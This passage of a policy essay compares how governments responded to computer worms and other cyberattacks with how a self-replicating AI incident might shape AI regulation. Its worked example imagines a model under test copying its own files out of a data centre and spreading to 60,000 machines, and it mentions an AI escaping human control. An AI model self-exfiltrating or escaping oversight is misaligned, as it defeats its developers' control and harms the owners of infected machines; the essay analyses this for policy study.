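| Mirai, 2016 | Laws on connected devices | Binding | Yes | California's yes, most others too recent | 2 years 2 months | 3 years 5 months, on manufacturers |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | NHS programme, US charter, sanctions, insurance exclusions | Mostly | NHS programme in part, others barely | Mostly | 6 months at most | 1 year, on hospitals, under an older EU law |

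The quickest measures needed the fewest people to agree. DARPA could pay for CERT out of its own budget, and the Philippine Congress already had a bill. The laws that followed Mirai took longest because they imposed costs on manufacturers.

The table makes the record look better than it was because it omits reforms that never started. The virus bills of 1989, Representative Putnam's draft and the PATCH Act all failed, and the White House never set up the policy group that GAO recommended after the Morris worm. Across these six outbreaks, reforms mostly failed at the proposal stage, and those that were adopted usually lasted, as Downs would expect.

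### How quickly attention faded

No good measure of public attention covers all six outbreaks. Weekly counts of news stories would be the obvious choice, but nobody seems to have published them for these worms. Security spending is a poor substitute because it tends to grow as more business moves online, with or without an outbreak, and companies rarely say what prompted a purchase.

*Rebooting Congressional Cybersecurity Oversight* (2020), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists at least 56 congressional hearings on cybersecurity in 2017 and 2018, the years that included WannaCry and NotPetya. It lists at least 13 between January 2019 and its publication a year later. The rate fell from about 2.3 a month to about one.

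That looks like Downs's cycle, but the figures are too rough to support a firm conclusion. Both counts are minimums, and the House changed hands in January 2019, which usually delays committee work. Many of the hearings also had nothing to do with worms. *Rebooting Congressional Cybersecurity Oversight* lists one on the budget of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, which Congress held eleven days after WannaCry appeared but would have held anyway.

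Hearings are also a poor measure of results. *Cybersecurity* (Tehan, 2018), a list compiled for lawmakers, shows that 27 cybersecurity bills had received committee consideration or passed at least one chamber in that Congress by November 2018. Yet CNAS concluded that Congress's recent oversight had not led to laws that demonstrably improved national cybersecurity.

The dates of the laws are better evidence. The Congressional Research Service (2017) found that most major US cybersecurity provisions dated from before 2002. If outbreaks drove legislation, the years from Code Red to Conficker should have produced more laws. The next group of laws came on December 18, 2014, when President Obama signed five cybersecurity bills, six years after Conficker appeared and 20 months before Mirai. Among other things, they gave NIST a formal role in developing voluntary standards.

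Attention can also move elsewhere before people get bored. Inside Cybersecurity's *A real cyber policy push is unfolding beyond the investigative spotlight* says only "a couple of reporters" attended a House hearing on cybersecurity because the press was busy with the investigations into Russian election meddling. It suggests that Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance similarly distracted from cybersecurity policy from 2013 to 2015. This is only one journalist's impression.

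Patching rates could show whether computer owners stayed alert, but researchers tracked infected web servers after Code Red and infected home computers after Conficker, so comparing the two does not reveal a trend. The only fair comparison is from English hospitals, which in 2019 dealt with the second of two dangerous flaws much faster than the first. The alerts about both flaws came two years after WannaCry, so the hospitals' new procedure explains the improvement better than fresh memories of the worm do.

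It is just as hard to say whether networks became safer. CNAS quotes the security lawyer Paul Rosenzweig, who wrote that there were "no universally recognized, generally accepted metrics" for measuring improvement. One reason was that companies did not have to report serious breaches to the federal government.

Research on whether cyber incidents act as focusing events is also thin. *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty* (Lewallen, 2021) gives one reason they might work badly in the United States. New technology puts more kinds of property at risk, so more committees and agencies can claim responsibility for protecting it. Congress, unsure what the problem is, relies heavily on officials as witnesses and asks how existing rules might apply. According to Lewallen, divided authority can lead to piecemeal responses and a reliance on old rules that suits the regulated industries.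 Seventeen committees held the hearings of 2017 and 2018, which is consistent with this account.

Fading attention may matter less than Downs's cycle implies. The first law to follow Mirai came more than two years later, and Britain's came more than six years later. By then public attention to the attack on Dyn had faded, but officials and campaigners were still working on the problem. Where nobody kept working on it, as with Putnam's bill, the loss of attention ended the effort.

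### Which explanation fits the table?

The amount of damage a worm caused predicts very little about the response. NotPetya cost roughly $10 billion and led to no new duty on software makers, while the Morris worm probably cost less than $10 million and led to the creation of CERT within two weeks. Mirai contributed to more product law than any other worm, although its best-known attack made some popular websites hard to reach for parts of a day.

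Having an identified culprit seems to affect what kind of response follows, but the evidence is mixed. The Philippine Congress acted within six weeks because the police had a suspect and no law to charge him under. Nobody had identified Conficker's author when the main response took place, and no binding rule followed. But German police arrested Sasser's author within about a week, and the arrest didn't lead to new rules. Mirai is the clearest counterexample, because its creators pleaded guilty but the laws that followed bind manufacturers rather than attackers.

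Kingdon's explanation, that change comes when a remedy is ready, fits better. The Philippine bill had been pending for four years, and Michael Howard's group at Microsoft had prepared its methods before Bill Gates wrote his memo. But the bills of 1989, Putnam's draft and the PATCH Act were also ready, and they all failed. Other changes came without a ready remedy. DARPA set up CERT without an earlier plan, and British officials wrote their standard for connected devices after Mirai. A ready draft helps a legislature act in a hurry, but if the pressure lasts for years, there is time to write one.

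Repeated attacks can supply that pressure. Microsoft reformed after a series of worms, and officials kept seeing new examples of botnets like Mirai. But the US government saw Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser within three years and still left software security to the market. That didn't change after WannaCry and NotPetya struck within seven weeks of each other. Repetition isn't always necessary either, since one worm led to the creation of CERT and another led to the Philippine law.

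The interests of the firms that would have to pay explain more rows of the table than any other factor. Five of the six outbreaks exploited weaknesses in software from established suppliers, and no government responded to any of those five by imposing a duty on the suppliers within five years. Laws against attackers cost the suppliers nothing. The sixth, Mirai, infected devices made by thousands of smaller manufacturers, many of them abroad, and giving each device its own password was cheap.

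Two cases contradict even this explanation. Microsoft spent about $100 million reviewing Windows, though no law required it. The reforms may still have been in its interest, since losing customers could have cost more, but an explanation that can be stretched to fit any outcome predicts little. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a stronger counterexample because it imposes expensive duties on rich software companies, and the European Commission used WannaCry to help justify it.

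Six cases are too few to settle the question. Mirai is the only outbreak for which the table lists a duty on manufacturers, and it combined a cheap remedy, weak opposition and repeated attacks. Any one of these could have been decisive, or all three may have been necessary.

### Shai-Hulud, a worm in a software library

All six outbreaks began before 2018, so a more recent worm is a useful check. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of ready-made code packages that programmers download. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for passwords and access keys, then used them to publish infected versions of any other packages that person maintained.

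On September 14, GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, learned of the attack. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that it removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm. This was a far more effective way to halt the spread than defenders had against Slammer or Conficker, because every new infection had to pass through one company's library.

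Governments issued advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, published *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) on September 23. The same day, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of more than 180 infected packages in *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). NCSC New Zealand published *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) on September 29.

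The CERT Coordination Center, which DARPA founded after the Morris worm, was also still at work. Its *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) appeared 15 days after GitHub learned of the attack and mentions that the worm had reached packages published by CrowdStrike, a large security company.

No government appears to have passed a law because of Shai-Hulud, but it is early to judge, since California took more than two years to pass one after Mirai. GitHub changed more. Before the worm, it already offered a safer way to publish packages, without long-lived access keys, but planned to let its use "grow organically". Afterwards, it said it would require either this method, a second proof of identity at login, or keys that expire within seven days.

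The changes came too slowly to prevent a second wave, which Fortinet dates to November 24, 2025. GitHub had learned of the first wave 71 days earlier. GitHub explained in a later post that even changes programmers agree on can break their existing tools. Automatic blocking can also disrupt legitimate releases. People publish more than 30,000 packages a day, so a scanner that wrongly blocked 1% of them would disrupt about 300 a day.

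The strongest measures came in mid-2026. GitHub says that in June it began freezing publishing from important accounts for 72 hours after their owner changes the e-mail address. The same month, it announced that the next major version of npm would stop running packages' installation scripts, which Shai-Hulud had used, unless the user approved them. In July, GitHub's update tool began waiting three days before suggesting a new release, except for security fixes, to give people time to notice an infected one.

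GitHub's response closely resembles Microsoft's response to the worms of 2001 to 2004. In both cases, the company with the most control over the product made it safer by default after repeated attacks, without a law requiring it. Allowing for the second wave in between, GitHub's nine months from the outbreak to a change in the defaults was also quick compared with the year that Windows XP users waited for their firewall update after Blaster. But GitHub had the same weakness as Microsoft, since it relied on voluntary adoption until attacks showed that too few people had adopted the protections.

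### Two attacks that were not worms

Worms might be less likely than other cyberattacks to prompt legislation. Two attacks on the United States that did not spread by copying themselves suggest this. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which sells software for managing networks. The officers used it to break into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. In May 2021, criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company shut its main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for five days, and many petrol stations ran dry.

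The government responded faster than it had to any worm. On May 12, five days after the pipeline closed, President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that officials had been drafting since SolarWinds. It called for security standards for software sold to the government and created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents. Later that month, the agency responsible for pipeline security, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, ordered pipeline companies to report attacks. Companies faced a binding requirement within three weeks of the shutdown, compared with more than three years after Mirai.

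Congress then passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and says fear of attacks related to Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency. A House committee staffer says in Defense Daily's *Recent Cyber Attacks Will Embolden Congress To Make Policy Changes* that mandatory reporting had been "sort of taboo" only a year earlier.

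ILOVEYOU had also disrupted many federal agencies without prompting such a fast response, so damage to agencies cannot fully explain this speed. SolarWinds was a foreign spying operation, which governments take more seriously than lost e-mail. The pipeline shutdown affected millions of drivers who would barely have noticed most worms. The agency overseeing pipelines already had the power to issue orders, so it did not have to wait for Congress.

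### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The review board worked rather like air-crash investigators. Biden's order told it to begin with SolarWinds, but it never published a review of that attack. In 2024, however, it publicly blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' e-mail. No federal body had made a comparable public finding about a software maker after the worms.

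The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, less than four years after the order that created it. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, points out that the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telephone and broadband networks, at the time. Like FEMA's Project Impact, the board had no law to protect it, so a new administration could end it without asking Congress.

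Some members of Congress want to bring the board back. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on November 18 that a new bill would create a board to cover both cybersecurity and AI, and add safeguards for the federal government's AI agents. A board created by law would be harder to abolish, though a president could still leave its seats empty.

### A reporting law that is still waiting

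The 2022 law is still in force, but no company has yet had to report an attack under it. It will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA issues a rule defining who must report and what. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finalize it. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, delayed the rule further.

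*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. Congress passed the law ten months after the pipeline shutdown, but its main duty was still not in force more than four and a half years later.

Companies have used the time to argue for a narrower rule. *Regulatory Reset?* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the draft appeared to cover all but small businesses in sectors as broad as finance, healthcare and "commercial facilities". At a hearing in March 2025, Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, said its scope "went far beyond congressional intent". Some of the objections are reasonable, because companies that already report to other regulators would have to report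 twice. Still, the episode shows that the third stage of Downs's cycle, when people realise what a solution will cost, can continue after a law has passed, because opponents who lose in Congress can try again when an agency writes the details.

The delay also prolongs the lack of data that CNAS complained about in 2020. Reporting would help officials learn how common such attacks are and which defences fail, although it would not have stopped either attack.

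### CISA's staff

Congress created CISA in 2018 and gave it an extra $650 million after SolarWinds. But by June 2025 the agency had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce (Geller 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*).

The administration's plans since then have been hard to reconcile. Early in 2026, CISA's acting director planned to hire more than 300 people. But the White House's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more posts and cut over $700 million, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). State and local officials and industry leaders told one senator that the agency had become less responsive. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to investigate the effect of the cuts.

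By September, about 250 prospective CISA recruits were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They would replace about a quarter of the people who had left, and the proposed budget would cut more than three times as many posts as they would fill.

Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA also has no place on the task force, which President Trump announced in October. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. The government had spent years building an agency with those contacts, then set up another body when a new kind of incident alarmed officials.

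The agency's prospects may improve after the Democrats' victory in November. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, reports that the Democrats in line to lead the two homeland security committees want to reverse the cuts and speed up hiring. A law protected CISA's existence but not its staff, and for now the agency is a good example of what Downs described, an office that outlasts the alarm with less money than its work requires.

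Businesses are pressing CISA to narrow the law that would require them to report attacks, but industry groups are keener to preserve a voluntary one, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It encourages companies to exchange information about threats and protects them from some lawsuits if they do. The act expires on December 11, 2026. Associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew it for ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). In 2020, CNAS found little evidence that such sharing had substantially improved companies' defences.

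## Whether the pattern carries over to AI

Worms rarely led to rules for the companies whose products they exploited, and Mirai was the main exception. An AI outbreak could bring a stronger response because many people already fear AI. It could also bring a weaker one because the companies involved are rich and governments want their products. Writers on AI warning shots disagree about which is more likely.

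### What people expect from a warning shot

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the basic case for optimism. Governments are bad at acting on abstract technical risks, but after an incident, advocates can ask them to respond to a failure that has already happened. Politicians could then become willing to discuss mandatory oversight, limits on deployment or even a pause. But they can discuss a measure without enacting it, as happened with the PATCH Act after WannaCry.

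The Foundation for American Innovation hopes for better institutions rather than stricter laws. Its essay on the Hugging Face attack builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that complex technology produces accidents however well people manage it. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The foundation proposes learning from the accidents instead, since they may cost less than a redesign. It considers accidents most useful when they do little damage and are easy to reconstruct, like the Morris worm, and says we should treat these "as a gift". It warns that banning whole categories of experiments could hold back progress without making anyone safer.

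The Morris worm only partly supports the idea that an incident leads to effective governance. It led to the creation of CERT, a response team, but CERT would hardly have reduced the size of the outbreak had it already existed. A response team is also useful only if people can still contain whatever has escaped. The worms provide no evidence about research bans, because none of the main measures that followed them banned a kind of research.

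*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by a campaigner for a pause in AI development, is more doubtful that events persuade anyone by themselves. It argues that a disaster moves people only if they already have a view of the world that the disaster confirms, quickly recognise what has happened, and know what to do next. Its hypothetical example is an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients. The news arrives one hospital at a time, and early reports blame a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

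Confusion of this kind was rare after worms, since researchers usually worked out how a worm spread within days. People argued about who was to blame, and after WannaCry Microsoft received little of the blame. The essay's advice to persuade people beforehand still makes sense, because a public that already blamed software makers might have held Microsoft more responsible. But preparation was not always necessary, as CERT and the British standard for connected devices showed.

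The most pessimistic account is *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that a superintelligent system would not act clumsily enough for people to stop it, so any warning shot has to come from a much weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they urgently needed to build better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say a smarter AI would have noticed the trick.

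Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Then a pandemic killed millions of people, and many experts thought a leak was at least possible. Banning the riskiest research would have affected few scientists, but in August 2025 it was still largely unrestricted around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

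They also give a counterexample. After September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to stop work on superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted to. This is close to Kingdon's theory, and it means even the pessimists think a warning shot could work.

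Others who worry about AI reject comparisons with past technologies altogether. They argue that most disasters leave politicians safe, so politicians can wait for a public outcry before acting. An AI that escaped human control could kill politicians too, and once they understand this, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. Supporters of this view cite nuclear weapons, where governments recognised the danger early and both the United States and the Soviet Union said after the Second World War that they wanted disarmament.

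The example is not very encouraging, since the two countries then built tens of thousands of warheads. The argument is also more about AI in general than about a limited outbreak. A worm that costs companies money does not threaten politicians' lives, so politicians would probably treat it like earlier worms unless they already saw it as a sign of something worse.

### Near misses can reassure people

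Whether people see a limited incident as a warning depends partly on psychology. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers count the near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards, even if the statistical risk has not changed. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) applies the idea to households, which may take fewer precautions once they know about earlier near misses.

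The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a house that trees happened to shield from a mudslide. Dillon calls the near miss "resilient" if the owner concludes that the house is safe, and "vulnerable" if the owner concludes that the mud almost destroyed it. Owners who feel safe are less likely to prepare for the next mudslide. Telling people about the harm that nearly occurred counteracts this. Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is, so accurate statistics alone may not persuade people to prepare.

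Other evidence is mixed. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which missed them. According to a study that Dillon describes, this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* found the opposite effect for computer security. People with experience of a near miss chose safer responses more often, at least when the researchers described the possible outcomes as gains.

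Both interpretations appeared after worm incidents. The Morris worm alarmed officials because of what it might have done, while Conficker looked harmless after April 1, 2009 passed quietly. A comment accompanying *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes people reasoning the same way about the Cold War, taking its many near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

A small AI incident could therefore weaken the case for rules if it were contained well. If a worm relied on a commercial model and the developer cut off its accounts within hours, the company could truthfully say that its safeguards had worked. An outbreak that did real damage would be harder to dismiss, because visible harm makes people feel vulnerable. However, this research is about individuals. Dillon says it is still unclear which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences decide together,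 as legislators do.

### What followed disasters in other fields

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events that activists used to argue for rules on a technology, and grades how much harm each did. Among these events, harm predicts the response about as poorly as it did for worms. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced safety rules that were already getting stricter. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory led to no significant policy change.

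Some events on the list had little to do with the rules that followed. Mad cow disease came from cattle feed, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody. Yet after both made the news, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply in many European countries, and several governments banned them. Like the Iraq example, this suggests that campaigners can use an event that is only loosely related to their cause. We can't tell from the list how often this works, because it includes only events that activists found useful.

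Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, ask when a crisis leads to international rules. They used published research and interviews with experts to compare three crises, which they chose because the scale and the type of response differed. The study concludes that the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 succeeded because the crisis met four conditions:

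- *Symmetric harm.* Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate.
- *Existing institutions.* Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already there.
- *Clear facts.* Experts understood how the panic was spreading and could agree on a diagnosis.
- *Concentrated authority.* Officials had emergency powers and could act without the usual approvals.

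The 2008 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. COVID-19 did far more harm, with perhaps 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but it led to little lasting international governance. It met few of these conditions, since governments disagreed about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but few international rules, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

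These conditions are plausible, but three cases cannot establish them. Wilkinson and colleagues drew the conditions from the same crises they use to illustrate them, and only one crisis met all four, so the study cannot show whether meeting three conditions would have been enough. They also credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack services such as hospitals, but according to their own footnote, the United Nations norms against such attacks date from 2015, two years before the worm.

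Wilkinson and colleagues advise drafting agreements before a crisis. In one of their examples, American officials had a full draft of an amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer years before countries agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest writing AI agreements in separate parts, so that governments can pick the ones that fit whatever crisis occurs.

### One outbreak with two possible origins

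A worked example shows how much the origin of an outbreak could matter. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 an AI worm spreads to 60,000 machines in 40 countries. The most powerful machines run the model, and the rest carry only the small program that calls it. If the number of infected machines doubled every three days, the worm would reach this size in about seven weeks, after 16 doublings. It disrupts factories, shipping companies and some clinics, but nobody dies. Halstead and Righetti's upper estimate for WannaCry works out at about $17,000 a machine, which would put the damage at roughly $1 billion.

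In one version of the incident, criminals build the worm around an open-weight model. In the other, a model being tested by a well-known American company copies its own files out of the data centre and spreads from there. Both cause the same damage. Researchers and campaigners who study AI warning shots have proposed eight criteria for predicting whether an event will lead to an effective response, and the table grades each version on all eight.

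| Criterion | Criminals' worm | Escaped model | Basis for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Pass | Uncertain | Laboratory tests |
| Early enough to act on | Pass | Uncertain | Guess |
| Makes a strong impression | Uncertain | Uncertain | Guess |
| Sudden | Uncertain | Pass | Partly the Hugging Face attack |
| Unexpected | Fail | Uncertain | Guess |
| People see AI as the cause | Uncertain | Pass | Partly the Hugging Face attack |
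| Turns people against AI development | Fail | Uncertain | Guess |
| A response is ready | Fail | Pass | Bills before Congress |

*Likelihood and timing.* The criminals' worm does better on both than an escaped model. Researchers in Toronto have already built something similar, though on a network where every machine was vulnerable. "Pass" here means only that such a worm is plausible, not that it would succeed on the real internet. A model that can escape from a guarded data centre and survive outside would have to be more capable, so it might come too late for new rules to help, but this is a guess because nobody knows how much time would remain.

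*Impression and surprise.* A worm that mostly hurts companies might interest the public as little as NotPetya did, and far less than the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. People expect criminals to use new technology, so the criminals' worm would surprise few. An escape would have surprised almost everyone in 2025, but it would be less surprising after the Hugging Face attack. In both versions the infections would build up over seven weeks, but an escape could become news in a single day, when the company admits it.

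*Cause and blame.* Investigators would find the criminals' model on infected machines and could use it to show that AI was involved. The public might still blame the criminals, or the owners who had left their machines open to attack. If a model escaped from its developer, the developer would be the only obvious company to blame, provided that it recognised its model and came forward. OpenAI took about a week to do so after the Hugging Face attack.

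The easiest response to a worm released by criminals is better defence, which probably means more AI. The three bills in Congress in December 2026 would also do little against such a worm, because they cover advanced models, not modest open-weight ones. The SAFE AI Act's clauses on internal testing and liability would be well suited to an AI escape, though its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

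The grades are too rough to add together, and several could easily be wrong. For instance, if the public blamed the company that had released the open-weight model, the criminals' worm might turn people against AI development after all. But if the grades are right, the more likely kind of outbreak is less likely to lead to rules for AI companies. Someone who expects a self-replicating AI incident to bring about regulation should therefore say which kind they mean.

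The criminals' worm may do more to bring about international rules than an escape from an American company would. It would infect vulnerable machines in both the United States and China, which comes close to the symmetric harm in Wilkinson and colleagues' study. After an escape, China could blame American carelessness, and the company would hold most of the evidence. But the criminals' worm could also divide the two countries if it ran on a Chinese model, as the copies in Palisade's tests did. The US government might then restrict Chinese models, much as the FCC has restricted some router makers. Neither incident would meet the condition that institutions are already in place. Several countries have AI safety institutes, but Wilkinson and colleagues say these still need formal powers to act in a crisis.

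### Reasons the worms could mislead

Public fear is the best reason to expect an AI outbreak to lead to more effective governance than worms did. Hardly anyone in 2003 thought that Slammer was an early sign of human extinction, but serious people say such things about AI, and most American adults think it is developing too fast. Many voters would already share the concerns of a politician who proposed rules after an AI outbreak. But this fear is a limited predictor of new rules, since it was already widespread when the Senate's bipartisan talks stalled in September 2026.

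People may also find it harder to agree on what happened than they did during the early outbreaks. *Warning shots*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether societies can still recognize a warning shot when political groups get their information from separate sources. Most of the worms in this history spread before this division was a serious problem.

The small number of companies building the leading models could help or hinder regulation. A regulator could watch them much more easily than the thousands of companies that make cameras and routers. But governments imposed legal duties on the camera makers and none on Microsoft, and AI developers resemble Microsoft far more. Wilkinson and colleagues put private investment in AI in the United States at $110 billion a year. Testing and containing advanced models also costs much more than giving each camera its own password.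 If the interests of the companies that have to pay explain which worms led to binding rules, AI is closer to the cases that led to none.

Rivalry with China is a mostly new obstacle to regulation. Putnam's opponents in 2003 did not argue that his bill would help a foreign power overtake the United States. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States sees no reason to limit its AI industry through international agreements, and China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models and training. A domestic law does not need China's consent, but its opponents can still argue that it would slow only the United States. In this respect, regulating AI would probably be harder than the worm cases suggest.

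AI companies can also sell a remedy. WannaCry is a partial precedent, because customers who wanted to be safer could buy Windows 10. The Foundation for American Innovation praises Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which large technology companies use the Mythos model to make their critical software more secure. Such work would be a sensible response to a worm released by criminals, and it does not rule out regulation. But it gives politicians something to support that costs the industry nothing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts this, and the prediction looks stronger for computer attacks than for most other AI disasters.

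The speed at which AI changes could matter more than any of these differences. If lawmakers responded to the Hugging Face attack at the pace California responded to Mirai, a law would pass in September 2028 and take effect in December 2029. AI models may change enormously in that time, whereas cameras changed little over a similar period. A rule could count as durable policy because it was still in force after five years, yet cover systems that nobody uses any more.

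Fast progress may also bring more incidents, which could keep officials working on the problem. But people can get used to a steady series of them, especially if each is only slightly worse than the last. The worms provide evidence for both outcomes, since repeated incidents helped bring about laws after Mirai but not between Code Red and Sasser.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts could in principle settle some of this, but most published ones estimate how likely regulation is, not how much more likely an incident would make it.

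| Forecast | Probability | When forecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress substantively regulates AI before 2026 | 1% | Late 2025 |
| The US government mandates safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029 | About 35% | August 2025 |
| A US law or executive order adds an AI safety requirement for companies in 2026 | 26% | May 2026 |

The first row comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, and Congress indeed passed no such legislation. The second comes from Metaculus' *Will community prediction rise for AI safety checks* (2025). Its figure is much higher partly because it allows three more years and counts regulations and executive orders as well as laws. The third, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, is weak evidence because it is a small play-money market. The White House task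 force's later demand for outside auditors may not count as an executive order.

Forecasters gave all three figures before the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, the 35% figure might seem to include some allowance for future incidents. It does, but there is no way to tell how much. By the rules of probability,

P(rule) = P(incident) × P(rule if incident) + P(no incident) × P(rule if no incident)

If forecasters had thought a serious AI incident was 50% likely before the deadline, their 35% forecast would be consistent with very different beliefs about the effect an incident would have.

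| What forecasters believe about an incident | Chance of a rule if it happens | Chance of a rule if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 35% | 35% |
| It doubles the chance of a rule | 47% | 23% |
| There will be no rule without it | 70% | 0% |

In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public estimated the chance of a smaller AI disaster and said when they expected a major government to restrict the release of a model. The survey asked these questions separately, so the answers do not show whether people expect the disaster to cause the restriction.

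The workshop behind *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* came closer, because some of its questions were directly about how likely a policy response would be with and without a warning shot. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, brought together AI specialists and professional forecasters. The participants started from four possible states of the world in 2030 and looked for the developments most likely to lead to each.

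These are the right questions, but the answers can still overstate an incident's effect. A serious AI incident is more likely if AI improves quickly, and governments might regulate more then, even without an incident. A forecaster could therefore honestly answer 47% and 23% while believing that the incident itself would change nothing. It would help to ask about specific events, such as the two versions of the worm above, and about specific bills, and to repeat the questions after each real incident.
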